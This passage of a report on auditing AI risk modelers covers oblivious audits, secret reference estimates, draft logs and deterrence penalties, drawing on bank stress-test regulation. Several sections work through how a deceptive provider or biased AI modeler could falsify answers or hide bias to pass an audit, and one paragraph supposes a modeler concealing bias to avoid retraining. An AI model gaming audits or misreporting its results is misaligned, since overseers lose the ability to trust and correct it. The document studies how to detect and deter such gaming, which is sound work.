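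Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended Sandroni's theorem to tests without a fixed end date, provided they reject a forecaster using only the forecasts and outcomes so far. Some other tests without an end date escape the result, but they need forecasts for situations that never arose. An auditor with a model's code could get these forecasts by running the model on other inputs, but an audit with a deadline still falls under Sandroni's original theorem. That theorem doesn't show that the right mixture is easy to find. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving problems thought to be too hard for computers.

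Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) found a more practical solution in *Comparative Testing of Experts*. Their test compares two forecasters' probabilities with what actually happened. If one of them knows the true probabilities, then after a fixed time the test almost always favors her, unless the two made nearly the same forecasts on all but a few days. An ignorant forecaster can protect herself against any weather by randomizing her forecasts, but she can still lose to a rival who knows more.

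The comparison can be slow when events are rare. Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of failing each day, and one forecaster reports 2 percent while the other reports 1 percent. The outcomes would take about 800 days on average to favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1. If all these probabilities were a hundred times smaller, it would take about a hundred times as long. In the running example, the reference estimates serve as the rival forecast, but most safety models have too few outcomes to decide between the two forecasts.

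These theorems show that an ignorant forecaster can pass by letting past errors and chance determine her forecasts, so she can't also bias them in a chosen direction, such as by keeping them low. A forecaster who always reports 1 percent when the truth is 2 percent should see about 20 events in 1,000 cases instead of the 10 her forecasts imply, an excess of more than three standard deviations. The theorems therefore imply that passing a public audit is weak evidence of a modeler's knowledge, but not that a biased modeler can pass any such audit. An informed modeler, unlike an ignorant one, can also recognize the questions on which outcomes are too rare to expose a bias.

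### Hiding which answers count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when a company sees an auditor's questions. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which gave a false impression of how well it policed scams.

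Godinot and colleagues study a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. The auditor sends n cases and compares the rate of favorable decisions in two groups. The company passes if the difference between the rates is at most a tolerance ε. It can falsify individual answers without changing the model it really uses. If the true difference is d and the smaller group has n_min cases, the company must change at least

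m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers to pass. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, each change moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. Hiding an excess of one percentage point therefore takes only two changes in 400.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include k verification items, which are cases where the auditor already knows how the company's system treats ordinary users. The probability that at least one of them has a changed answer is

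1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognize a verification item. If q is 0.8 and the company changes two answers in 400, five verification items detect the manipulation 2 percent of the time, and fifty detect it 18 percent of the time.

In the oblivious audit, the company has to answer without knowing which answers count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of N candidate cases.
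2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint that would expose any later change.
3. The auditor draws n candidates at random and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval. This technique lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

The company now has to reduce the difference across all the candidates, and by enough to allow for an unlucky draw. The main theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

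m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates. Suppose the auditor draws 400 cases from 2,000 candidates, with both sets split evenly between the two groups, and the company wants to pass 95 percent of the time. The square-root term is then 0.21. To hide the same excess of one percentage point, the company would have to change 220 answers, or 11 percent of them instead of half a percent. With five verification items, the auditor would detect this 37 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

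The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because the company can leave a margin of 0.21 only if the tolerance is at least that large. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the true difference is 0.06, the company can at most remove the difference completely. That takes 60 changes, which five verification items would detect 11 percent of the time. The theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, although the paper sometimes calls it a lower bound. Fewer changes may be enough, because the margin comes from a conservative inequality.

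Without a margin against bad luck, the company would need ten changes in 2,000, the same share as two in 400. Hiding the cases therefore makes detection more likely only because the company needs that margin, and a company willing to fail half the time needs almost none.

Godinot and colleagues calculated what it would take to hide half the difference between groups in three public datasets. In their calculation, the auditor examines half the candidates and the company aims to pass 80 percent of the time. The table shows four of their seven settings, with 50 verification items.

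| Dataset and groups | Changes if the company knows the cases | Changes in the oblivious audit | Detected if the company knows the cases | Detected in the oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS), by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS), by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
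| Hate speech (HateDay), by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In all seven settings, the theorem's margin is larger than the tolerance. The figures for the oblivious audit therefore assume that the company removes the whole difference instead of half. This doubles the share of changed answers, so the lower detection rates roughly double. The rates come from the formulas above, so they don't show how a real company would respond. In the hate speech data, the smaller group makes up only 8 percent of the cases, and a few changes are enough to hide the difference under either kind of audit.

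The guarantee covers only the candidates, which both sides know. A company could behave well on all of them and differently elsewhere, so the candidates have to represent real use. The auditor also needs the authority to make the company take part.

An auditor of risk models can get much of the benefit without cryptography by drawing the models to review only after the modeler has delivered all 400. Private retrieval becomes useful if the auditor then has to ask the modeler about particular models, because those requests would reveal which ones are under review.

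Verification items are harder to adapt, because even an honest modeler may not produce the same result twice. The auditor could send some questions a second time as an ordinary client and compare the modeler's two results. If a modeler's results on the same question vary half as much as results between modelers, about 78 pairs give 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.2 spreads between audited and unaudited work. This comparison needs no reference estimates, but it misses a modeler that is equally biased in both kinds of work, and it works only if the modeler can't tell which requests come from the auditor.

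### Private reference estimates

Godinot and colleagues compare their oblivious audit with an earlier method from *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier method, the auditor uses independent knowledge of the correct answers to detect manipulated ones. This works as long as the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. The oblivious audit relaxes that condition by hiding which cases the auditor looks at.

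In the running example, only the auditor knows the reference estimates. A modeler that doesn't know them can't control its average deviation precisely, because honest variation moves the yearly average by about 0.05 spreads. If its true bias is 0.08, the pooled test flags it about half the time. A modeler that knew every reference estimate could keep its average at 0.08 each year and never cross the threshold.

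Such control would still become detectable over several years. After ten years, an average of 0.08 is about five standard errors from zero. The yearly averages would also be almost identical, while an honest modeler's would scatter by about 0.05. But ten years is a long time to wait, so the auditor should keep the reference estimates private at least until the modeler has delivered its models.

### Why clever questions don't help much

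In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show that, for very flexible models, an auditor can't make up for a lack of secrecy by choosing especially revealing questions. They use the manipulation-proof framework of Yan and Zhang, described earlier, in which a company answers truthfully but can later switch to another model that fits the same answers.

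If the company's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling, even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. This is because an answer to one question places no limit on the answers to any other. The result also holds for models that can fit any pattern with a bounded rate of error. In experiments on common models for tabular data, the more flexible types were harder to audit robustly.

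An AI system that writes risk models is probably close to this extreme. It can treat two similar power plants differently, so an auditor who has checked one can't assume the other was treated the same way. The auditor loses little by sampling at random within each level of stake, and a random sample is easier to defend as fair.

Committing to the models before the draw also removes much of the problem, because the result depends on the company being free to switch. If the auditor records a fingerprint of all 400 models on delivery, the modeler can't change the unchecked ones after the draw. The sample then supports conclusions about all the delivered models, but not about models the same AI system will write next year.

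### What each level of disclosure reveals

The same logic applies to the work behind each model. The table lists the levels of disclosure that Chou and colleagues compare. Each row adds to the one above.

| What the auditor receives | Fitted model with edited parameters | Favorable model picked from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
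| Training data and code | Identified | Passes |
| Search plan registered in advance | Identified | Identified |

Pre-registration means committing to a plan before the analysis begins, as researchers do in clinical trials. The last row holds only if the plan is specific. A plan that allows 100 models and doesn't state how to choose among them leaves the modeler as free as before. The plan also has to include the step from an estimate to a conclusion. Many of Claude Code's plans left out this step in one experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues.

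The plan itself can be biased. A modeler can often predict which way a choice will push the result, as the persona experiments of Miao and colleagues suggest, so it could register a plan that favors safety before running anything. The auditor can look for this by comparing the registered plans with those of neutral modelers on the same questions, and can start before any results exist.

With complete logs, an auditor can check more directly by counting how often the modeler submits the safer-looking draft. Suppose the modeler writes two independent drafts of each of 400 models and submits one. An honest modeler should submit the safer-looking draft about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 10. As calculated earlier, a modeler can reach a bias of 0.2 spreads by deliberately picking the safer draft in about 140 models. It would then submit the safer draft about 270 times in total, seven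 standard deviations too many. In the pooled test, the same bias gives a result only four standard errors from zero.

The log test becomes more powerful when drafts resemble each other. If the two drafts differ half as much, each deliberate choice gains half as much, so the modeler has to deliberately choose the safer draft in about 280 models to reach the same bias. The count of safer drafts then exceeds the expected 200 by 14 standard deviations. The test also doesn't use reference estimates, so an error they share can't affect it. But honest modelers may have good reasons to prefer one direction. For example, a more thorough draft probably includes more ways for a system to fail, which makes the system look less safe. The auditor should therefore compare the count with those in neutral modelers' logs rather than with 200.

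The logs have to come from a system that the modeler doesn't control. Chou and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs of training can show that a model could have come from a certain training run, but not that the developer supplied honest data or disclosed every other run. If the modeler works in an environment that automatically records each run, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the modeler's account. Even then, a modeler that can predict which way a choice will move the result doesn't need to try the alternatives and leaves no discarded drafts, so the auditor has to look for bias in the plans or the results.

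### When monitoring reduces what the modeler finds out

Complete logs could also discourage useful work. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) consider a regulator who relies on a bank's own risk models to decide whether the bank may invest. The bank can build several models and show the regulator only some of them. Monitoring reveals the rest with a probability q that the regulator announces in advance.

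In their example, the bank can invest $1 in a project that pays $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world. The bank has debts, so its creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails. Its shareholders therefore gain from the project in state 2, even though the project's total value is negative.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
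| Total expected value | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Expected value to shareholders | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that only distinguishes state 1 from the other three. If the regulator sees everything, a detailed model leads to investment in state 4 alone, which is worth 0.15 to the shareholders on average. With only the crude model, the regulator allows investment in states 2, 3 and 4, because their average total value is positive. That is worth 0.185 to the shareholders, so the bank doesn't build the detailed model. The total value is then 0.05.

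If the regulator never monitors, the bank builds both models and shows only the crude one. It uses the detailed model privately to avoid the bad investment in state 3. The total value rises to 0.10, so full monitoring is worse than none in this case.

Moderate monitoring is better still. The bank gains 0.08 from avoiding state 3, but loses 0.22 if the regulator finds the detailed model and forbids investment in state 2. It will build the detailed model if the probability of monitoring is at most 0.08/0.22, or about 36 percent. At that level, the average total value is about 0.12.

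The conclusion changes if the bank has less debt. When it owes $0.80 instead of $1, the shareholders lose more from a bad investment in state 3 and gain less from one in state 2. The bank then builds the detailed model even under full monitoring, and the total value reaches its maximum of 0.15. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a lot or very little from better information, and that a lower probability of monitoring is better when the gain is moderate. Their result is about how much information the bank produces, so a bank might respond with cruder models, not necessarily fewer.

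A developer could respond to complete logs in a similar way. If every pessimistic draft might later count as evidence against the modeler, the developer has a reason to train or instruct the modeler to write fewer. The auditor would then get a clean log and a less careful model. In the example, the regulator can't require a particular model, but an auditor often can. Requiring a minimum set of drafts and pessimistic checks for every question would limit this response, at least for the required work.

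### The case against secrecy

The debate over secret tests is most developed in banking. Every year, the US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession, and it uses the results to help set their capital requirements. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed published only a broad description of these models until 2018. From 2019 it also disclosed more about certain equations and key variables, and showed how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios.

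Covas (2024) objected to this secrecy on legal grounds, arguing in testimony to a US House committee that the models are in effect rules. The Administrative Procedure Act would then require the Fed to publish them for comment before applying them. Banking groups also sued. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the tests had no meaningful appeals process, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was one of the plaintiffs. An audit of AI modelers could face the same complaint, because a developer may lose contracts over a flag and can't contest it without knowing how the auditor reached it.

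Disclosure can also improve a test. Waller (2025), a Fed governor, argued in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that publishing the models would bring feedback that improves them and build confidence that the process is fair. Reference estimates also contain errors, and a developer whose modeler is wrongly flagged has a strong reason to find them.

In the theory of Leitner and Williams (2023), also titled *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, banks game the regulator's model if they know it, but if they don't, they may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing. The regulator can correct this excess caution by making the test easier. Even so, some disclosure may be better, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls aren't very costly. An AI modeler facing an unknown test might similarly avoid an unusual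 but better method and stay close to its peers.

A modeler can learn something about a secret test from each pass or fail, and ten results can distinguish up to 1,024 versions of it. A fresh random draw each year avoids this, because the modeler can't use last year's draw to predict this year's.

### The Fed opens its models

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish full documentation of its stress test models every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on material changes to the models (*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). It released the equations, variables and coefficients of its current models at the same time, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

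The one dissenting governor, Barr (2025), wrote in his statement on the proposals that disclosure would make the test weaker and less credible, partly because banks would game it. According to a critical statement that the Federal Reserve (2025) had published in April, banks that know the models and scenarios can adjust their balance sheets to get better results. Banks that comment on the models may also object only to the features that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that underestimate risk, which the statement calls a one-way ratchet.

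The ratchet would be a serious problem for an audit of risk models even if every objection were correct. Suppose each of the 400 reference estimates comes from one honest modeler, and the developer successfully challenges the 40 most cautious ones. If the auditor replaces those 40 with exact values, the average reference estimate moves about 0.18 spreads towards safety. That shift is enough to cancel a modeler's bias of the same size, which is about the smallest bias the pooled test can detect with such references. The auditor can avoid this by re-examining the 40 least cautious estimates as well.

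The Fed adopted the change on September 30, 2026, when it finalized its stress test reforms by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). In February it had left the capital requirements based on the stress test unchanged until 2027, so that it could first correct its models in response to comments (Federal Reserve 2026).

According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the final rules largely follow the proposals and set the models for the 2027 test. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count the larger loss. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. It expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with little change in their total. Barr dissented again and warned that the rules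 would significantly weaken the test.

No test has run under the new rules, so there is no evidence yet on who is right. If Barr is right, banks' results on the published models should improve, but their actual losses in bad times should not fall. Such a gap could take years to appear, as it did with the trading models that looked accurate until 2007.

### What to publish, and when

An auditor can meet many of the objections to secrecy by publishing the secret information once it no longer needs to be secret. Before the modeler delivers anything, the auditor can publish a fingerprint of each secret file, such as the reference estimates. When the auditor later releases the file, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This also protects the modeler, because the auditor can't change the reference estimates after seeing the modeler's results.

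The auditor can publish the method for the random draws in advance and take the random numbers from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held after delivery. The table shows how this could work in the running example.

| Part of the audit | Before the models are delivered | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, thresholds and list of choices | Public | Public |
| Models and choices to check | Not yet drawn, method public | Public |
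| Reference estimates and stake ratings | Secret, fingerprint public | Public |
| Questions sent through ordinary client access | Secret | Public, then replaced |
| Modeler's search plan and selection rule | Registered with the auditor | Open to challenge |
| Drafts and final models | Logged automatically, fingerprinted on delivery | Open to the auditor |

Publishing the thresholds helps the modeler somewhat, but the modeler can't place its average just below a threshold without the reference estimates. The power calculations for the pooled test also already assume a fixed threshold.

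Releasing the old reference estimates could eventually let a modeler predict new ones fairly well. The questions change every year, but if the same AI analysts keep producing the estimates, several years of releases would reveal their habits. The auditor can make prediction harder by changing the analysts and the base models from year to year, or by releasing the estimates only to a developer who disputes a flag.

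## Penalizing bias and limiting the harm of what goes undetected

Late random draws and private reference estimates make it harder for a modeler to prepare for an audit. The auditor must still decide how to respond when a test flags possible bias, and how to limit the harm from bias that no test detects.

### From a flag to a sanction

At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, an honest modeler passes a yearly test 95 percent of the time. If the auditor tests 20 honest modelers, the probability of at least one flag is

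1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An automatic sanction would therefore punish an honest modeler in almost two years out of three.

The share of flags that are false depends on how common and how large the bias is. Suppose two of the 20 modelers have a bias of 0.2 spreads in all 400 of their models. The pooled test produces about 2.9 flags a year on average, of which 0.9 are false. If the two have a bias of only 0.05 spreads, the test produces about 1.4 flags, of which 0.9 are false, so a flagged modeler is more likely to be honest than biased.

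The auditor could raise the threshold to keep the chance of any false flag among 20 modelers at 5 percent. The pooled test would still detect a bias of 0.2 about 88 percent of the time, but it would detect a bias of 0.124 only 37 percent of the time, down from 80 percent. The auditor could instead wait for a second flag the next year. An honest modeler gets two flags in a row only 0.25 percent of the time, while a modeler with a bias of 0.2 gets them 98 percent of the time. But if the first flag came from an error that all the reference estimates share, the second probably will too.

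A flag should trigger deep review before any sanction. The reviewers should first rule out a fault in the reference estimates or the assumed honest spread, and then look for the choices that produced the deviation. Twenty deep reviews alone are too few to confirm a small average bias, so here they mainly help explain the flag.

Precautions can start sooner, because they harm an honest modeler less than a sanction does. For example, the auditor could require a second, independent model for every new high-stakes question until the review ends. An honest modeler would face this about once in 20 years.

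European bank supervisors also use graded responses. In one yearly comparison of trading models, they singled out 13 of 49 banks for remedial action, according to *Regulators demand action on rogue market risk models*. Eight were "high priority" because their models gave outlying capital requirements for a set of test portfolios. After another such comparison, the supervisors' measures for 14 banks ranged from reviewing the model to requiring extra capital, according to *Fourteen EU banks face sanctions for poor market risk models*.

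### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a bias is worth G to the modeler or its developer if nobody detects it. The auditor detects it with probability p. Detection cancels the gain and adds a penalty F. The expected payoff from the bias is then

(1 − p)G − pF

An honest modeler gets zero, so the bias doesn't pay if

F > G(1 − p)/p

If the gain can't be reversed, for example because a client has already been paid for a system that shouldn't have been approved, the penalty must also offset that gain, so the condition becomes F > G/p. The table applies both conditions to the modeler that biases four high-stakes models.

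| How the auditor uses 20 deep reviews | Detection probability | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the gain remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all 400 models | 19% | 4.4 × gain | 5.4 × gain |
| Half from the high-stakes models, experts recognize bias half the time | 42% | 1.4 × gain | 2.4 × gain |
| Half from the high-stakes models, experts always recognize bias | 70% | 0.43 × gain | 1.43 × gain |

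Better sampling can reduce the necessary penalty by a factor of ten, which matters because the auditor may be unable to impose a large one.

False positives raise the necessary penalty. If the auditor punishes honest modelers with probability α, honesty has an expected cost of αF, and the condition becomes

F > G(1 − p)/(p − α)

With p at 19 percent and α at 5 percent, the penalty must be about six times the gain instead of 4.4. An honest modeler would then lose, on average, 0.3 times that gain a year. If p is no larger than α, no penalty deters the bias. A deep review that clears honest modelers therefore makes penalties more effective as well as fairer.

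A fixed penalty also deters large biases more easily than small ones. The yearly pooled test detects a bias of 0.2 about 99 percent of the time, so a penalty of 1 percent of the gain is enough if there are no false positives. It detects a bias of 0.05 only 26 percent of the time, so the penalty must be almost three times the gain. If the gain is proportional to the bias, deterring the smaller bias takes a penalty more than 70 times as large. A modest penalty may therefore lead a modeler to shrink its bias without removing it.

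### What an AI modeler can lose

A bank's shareholders lose money when a regulator penalizes the bank. An AI modeler has no money to lose, but an auditor with enough authority can have it withdrawn, require its developer to retrain it, or give its task to another modeler. Whether the deterrence condition applies here depends on whose choices these measures affect.

All three cost the developer money. If clients prefer models that make their systems look safe, G is the extra revenue from those clients and F is the cost of retraining and lost contracts. The condition then works much as it does for a bank, by giving the developer a reason to search for bias and remove it, though this helps less if the developer can't find the bias either.

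The condition applies directly to the AI system itself only if the system's modeling choices depend on what it expects to happen to it later. It is an open question whether current systems weigh such consequences when they write a risk model. A system that weighed them and preferred to avoid retraining could stop biasing its models or make the bias harder to detect. The condition doesn't account for the second response, because it treats the probability of detection as fixed.

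The same formula applies in training even if the system anticipates nothing. Suppose the developer uses audit results as a reward, with a penalty equal to the gain. Training then discourages a bias that the auditor detects 70 percent of the time, because its average reward is −0.4G, but encourages one detected 19 percent of the time, because its average reward is about +0.6G. The developer should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them to test the retrained modeler.

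Withdrawing a biased modeler can reduce harm even if it deters nothing, because the modeler stops writing models. But withdrawal works slowly when detection is unlikely. If the yearly probability of detection is 70 percent, a biased modeler works for 1.4 years on average before the auditor detects it. At 19 percent, it works for 5.4 years, and most AI systems would be obsolete before then. Withdrawal is also a weak penalty if a new version was due next month anyway, and the new version may have the same bias. The auditor should therefore keep one record for each developer across versions and penalize the developer.

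### Penalties after abnormal losses

An auditor could also wait for outcomes and penalize modelers whose optimistic estimates turn out badly. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, analyzes when this works for banks. The bank in his model has a fixed amount of capital, so a lower capital requirement lets it lend more. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces how the capital requirement depends on the risk model a bank reports, and what the bank will pay for each combination of report and losses.
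2. The bank learns the correct risk model. It reports that model or a more optimistic one. A false report has some cost, such as the effort of convincing the supervisor.
3. The bank lends as much as its capital requirement allows.
4. Some borrowers default, and the bank pays whatever the announced rule requires.

The regulator wants a rule under which no bank gains from a false report. In a simple version, a bank that reports low risk keeps a large profit if losses are low and nothing if they are high.

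For example, suppose a safe bank has low losses 90 percent of the time and a risky bank 60 percent of the time. The safe bank could earn 10 outside the scheme and the risky one 8, so each must expect at least that much to take part. The regulator lets a bank that reports low risk keep 11.1 if losses are low and nothing otherwise. A safe bank then earns about 10 on average. A risky bank that makes the same report earns 0.6 × 11.1, or about 6.7, which is less than the 8 it gets for an honest report. But if the risky bank had low losses 85 percent of the time, the false report would earn it about 9.4, and it would misreport unless doing so was costly enough.

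Colliard proves that if the possible risk models differ clearly enough in their predictions, such penalties can lead every bank to report honestly, even when a false report costs nothing. The regulator can then set the same capital requirements it would choose if it knew the true risks.

### Why these penalties fail for rare disasters

Risk models often make similar predictions about ordinary losses, for which there are plenty of data, and differ only on extreme ones. Colliard represents this by assuming that all the models make identical predictions for losses below some level. Losses below that level then provide no evidence of whether a bank was too optimistic.

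A bank that reports very low risk may hold so little capital that it fails before its losses are large enough to be evidence against its model. By the time the regulator has that evidence, the bank has no money left to pay a penalty. Colliard suggests the Belgian-French bank Dexia as an example. It had good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalization.

In this situation, the regulator can keep the ideal capital requirements, without overpaying some banks, only by treating failed banks differently. It has to rescue those that reported high risk and were unlucky, and leave the shareholders of optimistic banks with nothing. Governments may have good reasons to avoid such rescues. Colliard finds two alternatives:

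- **Higher capital requirements.** The regulator can make even the safest banks hold enough capital to survive until losses become informative. This works best if few banks are really that safe, because those banks end up lending too little.
- **A reward for reporting high risk.** The regulator can let a risky bank keep enough profit that it has no reason to pretend to be safe. This works best if few banks are risky, because each of them receives the reward.

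Penalties after failures are even weaker for the four biased high-stakes models. If each system's true failure rate is 9 in 10,000 a year, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 0.36 percent. To deter the modeler, a penalty that depends on a failure within the year would have to be about 277 times the gain. A developer could easily go bankrupt before paying that much, and the modeler might retire long before the failure. The auditor therefore has to detect the bias before a failure or reduce what the modeler can gain from it.

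### Making the estimate matter less

Colliard finds that if a regulator can't use any penalties, capital requirements should usually rise less steeply with reported risk than they ideally would. A bank then gains less from a false report, and the cost of making one may be enough to keep it honest. But the safest banks must hold more capital than they should, and the riskiest hold less.

Such rules are still useful when audits are expensive. In the published version, also called *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, the supervisor can discourage false reports by auditing the models, but still makes capital requirements less sensitive to the models to save on audits. A national supervisor may even tolerate some biased models if an international body sets requirements that differ from those the supervisor would prefer.

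Under the deterrence condition, reducing the modeler's gain also reduces the number of deep reviews the auditor needs. Suppose the largest penalty available equals the modeler's gain. To deter bias in four models, the auditor needs a detection probability above 50 percent, which takes 64 deep reviews drawn from all 400 models. If a new rule halves the gain and leaves the penalty unchanged, a probability above one third is enough, which takes 39 reviews. Such a rule might grant a limited permit for a favorable estimate instead of full approval, and extend the permit as operating experience accumulates.

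A change in the rule can also help an auditor interpret a flag. Colliard points out that honest modeling mistakes shouldn't depend on how much a bank gains from them. If the change makes a safe-looking result less valuable and the modeler's deviations shrink, honest error is a less likely explanation.

### How weak penalties work in practice

Under the Basel backtest, a bank whose losses exceed its value at risk too often must hold more capital. The basic multiplier of 3 rises by 0.4 after five exceptions in a year and by 1 after ten, so the largest increase is a third. The supervisor may also bar the bank from using the model.

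*Banks’ Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) compares this penalty with what banks can gain from a more lenient model. The data cover 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019. The banks reported 252 changes to their models, at least 146 of which lowered their capital requirements. For the 11 banks that disclosed amounts, the average reduction was more than $125 million a quarter. The penalty averaged at least $11 million a quarter across all the banks, and five banks never faced one.

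Both figures are amounts of capital rather than fines. The $11 million is a lower bound that already includes the quarters without a penalty. The $125 million comes from a shorter period, and some of the model changes may have been accurate. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the extra capital alone gives most banks little reason to avoid an optimistic model. Sizova concludes that the supervisor's other actions must provide most of the deterrence.

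In her data, these actions often don't appear to improve the models either. Once a bank faced the extra capital requirement, changing models was associated with about four times as many exceptions, and about five times as many even when the new model was stricter. These banks may have changed models at especially turbulent times, so the changes didn't necessarily make reporting worse. Revisions after a penalty appeared to work better in countries where supervisors had more training.

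Her evidence on whether bad results lead banks to revise their models is less reliable. In the 2022 version, one more exception in the past year makes a revision 10 percentage points less likely. In an earlier version, Sizova (2021), it makes a revision about 6 points more likely. The two versions cover different periods and use different statistical methods to isolate the effect of an exception. Sizova interprets both results as evidence of weak incentives, but the change in sign makes them weak support for that conclusion.

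In Sizova's theoretical model, a penalty of a given size has more effect on a bank that dislikes risk. She argues that the Basel penalties are set as if banks were more risk-averse than they are. An auditor knows even less about how an AI modeler would weigh a small chance of a large penalty, so the auditor would be unwise to rely on risk aversion to make up for a low probability of detection.

### Floors on inputs and outputs

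Some safeguards limit the harm from a biased model even if nobody detects the bias. One is an input floor, which sets the most favorable value a model may use for one assumption. In the earlier example of a machine with two redundant components, the auditor could require every model to assume that at least one percent of failures have a shared cause. The lowest failure probability a modeler could then prove would be about eleven in a million instead of one in a million.

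An input floor limits only one choice, so a modeler can still bias the others. An output floor limits the combined effect of all the choices because it applies to the final result. Under the Basel III output floor, a bank can't use internal models to reduce its capital requirement below 72.5 percent of what the regulator's standard method would give.

This floor is not yet fully in force in several major jurisdictions. The EU has applied the new framework since January 2025 but will apply the full floor only in 2032, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*. The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and will implement most of them on January 1, 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). It will phase in the floor by January 1, 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. The US proposal of March 2026 has no general floor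 of 72.5 percent. It instead removes most internal models for credit and operational risk and keeps them mainly for market risk, according to CEPS (2026), a European think tank.

A similar floor on individual risk models would be strict. If one honest spread is a factor of three in failure probability, a result at 72.5 percent of the standard estimate is only 0.29 spreads safer than the standard. A modeler that tries to make a system look safer by 2 spreads would gain almost nothing from the bias beyond that 0.29, so the auditor needs no penalty to deter larger biases where the floor applies.

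The floor has to apply to each model separately. The Basel floor sets a minimum for a bank's total requirement, so a very low estimate for one loan can pass if the others are high enough. If the 400 risk models had equal standard estimates and four of them gave estimates that were too low by a factor of nine, the total would fall by less than 1 percent, far too little to reach the 72.5 percent floor.

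### The cost to honest modelers

Floors also raise some honest failure estimates. If the standard method gives the average honest estimate for each question, about 38 percent of honest results would be more than 0.29 spreads safer than the standard. The floor would raise all of those failure estimates, making the average result 0.27 spreads too cautious. A lower floor, at one ninth of the standard estimate, would affect only about 2 percent of honest results but would allow a bias of up to 2 spreads.

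The floor is a bigger problem for systems that really are much safer than the standard method assumes. If a developer reduces a system's failure probability to a tenth of the standard estimate, a floor of 72.5 percent of that estimate makes the system look about seven times as dangerous as it is. The developer then gets little credit for the improvement and has less reason to make it.

Colliard also finds that a floor can make some banks report less honestly. The floor restricts lending by the safest banks, which raises interest rates. Riskier banks above the floor can then earn more from each loan, so they have more to gain from an optimistic model that lets them lend more. This effect depends on competition in the loan market and may not carry over to safety models. Colliard ranks floors below both penalties and a general reduction in risk sensitivity.

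CEPS argues against weakening the EU floor. It finds that the full Basel III rules add little to the capital European banks need as a group, and it finds no evidence that capital requirements have restricted lending in the euro area. This partly answers the concern about cost, but not the concern that individual safe banks lose the benefit of accurate models. Colliard's ranking also assumes that banks choose optimistic models on purpose. He agrees that a floor may be a reasonable solution if bad estimates are honest mistakes.

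For an audit, the choice depends on how good the standard method is and how much harm a false approval would do. A floor makes the most sense for high-stakes systems whose failures are too rare to check, because the auditor has little other protection in those cases.

### Taking the median of three modelers

The auditor can avoid choosing a standard method by asking three modelers to answer the same question independently and using the median result. If one reports an absurdly low failure probability, the median is the lower of the two honest estimates.

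If one of three modelers is biased, the median of their results will on average be at most 1/√π, or 0.56, spreads below the honest mean, however extreme the biased result. This is because the median can't be below the lower of the two independent honest estimates, which is on average that far below the mean. With a factor of three per spread, the failure estimate at this limit would be too low by a little less than half. The average of the three results has no such limit, because each extra spread of bias in one result moves it by a third of a spread.

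The table shows how far the combined result moves towards safety on average. In the last column, two of the three modelers have the bias.

| Bias in each biased modeler | Average, one biased | Median, one biased | Median, two biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 spreads | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1 spread | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 spreads | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| 4 spreads | 1.33 | 0.56 | 3.44 |
| 10 spreads | 3.33 | 0.56 | 9.44 |

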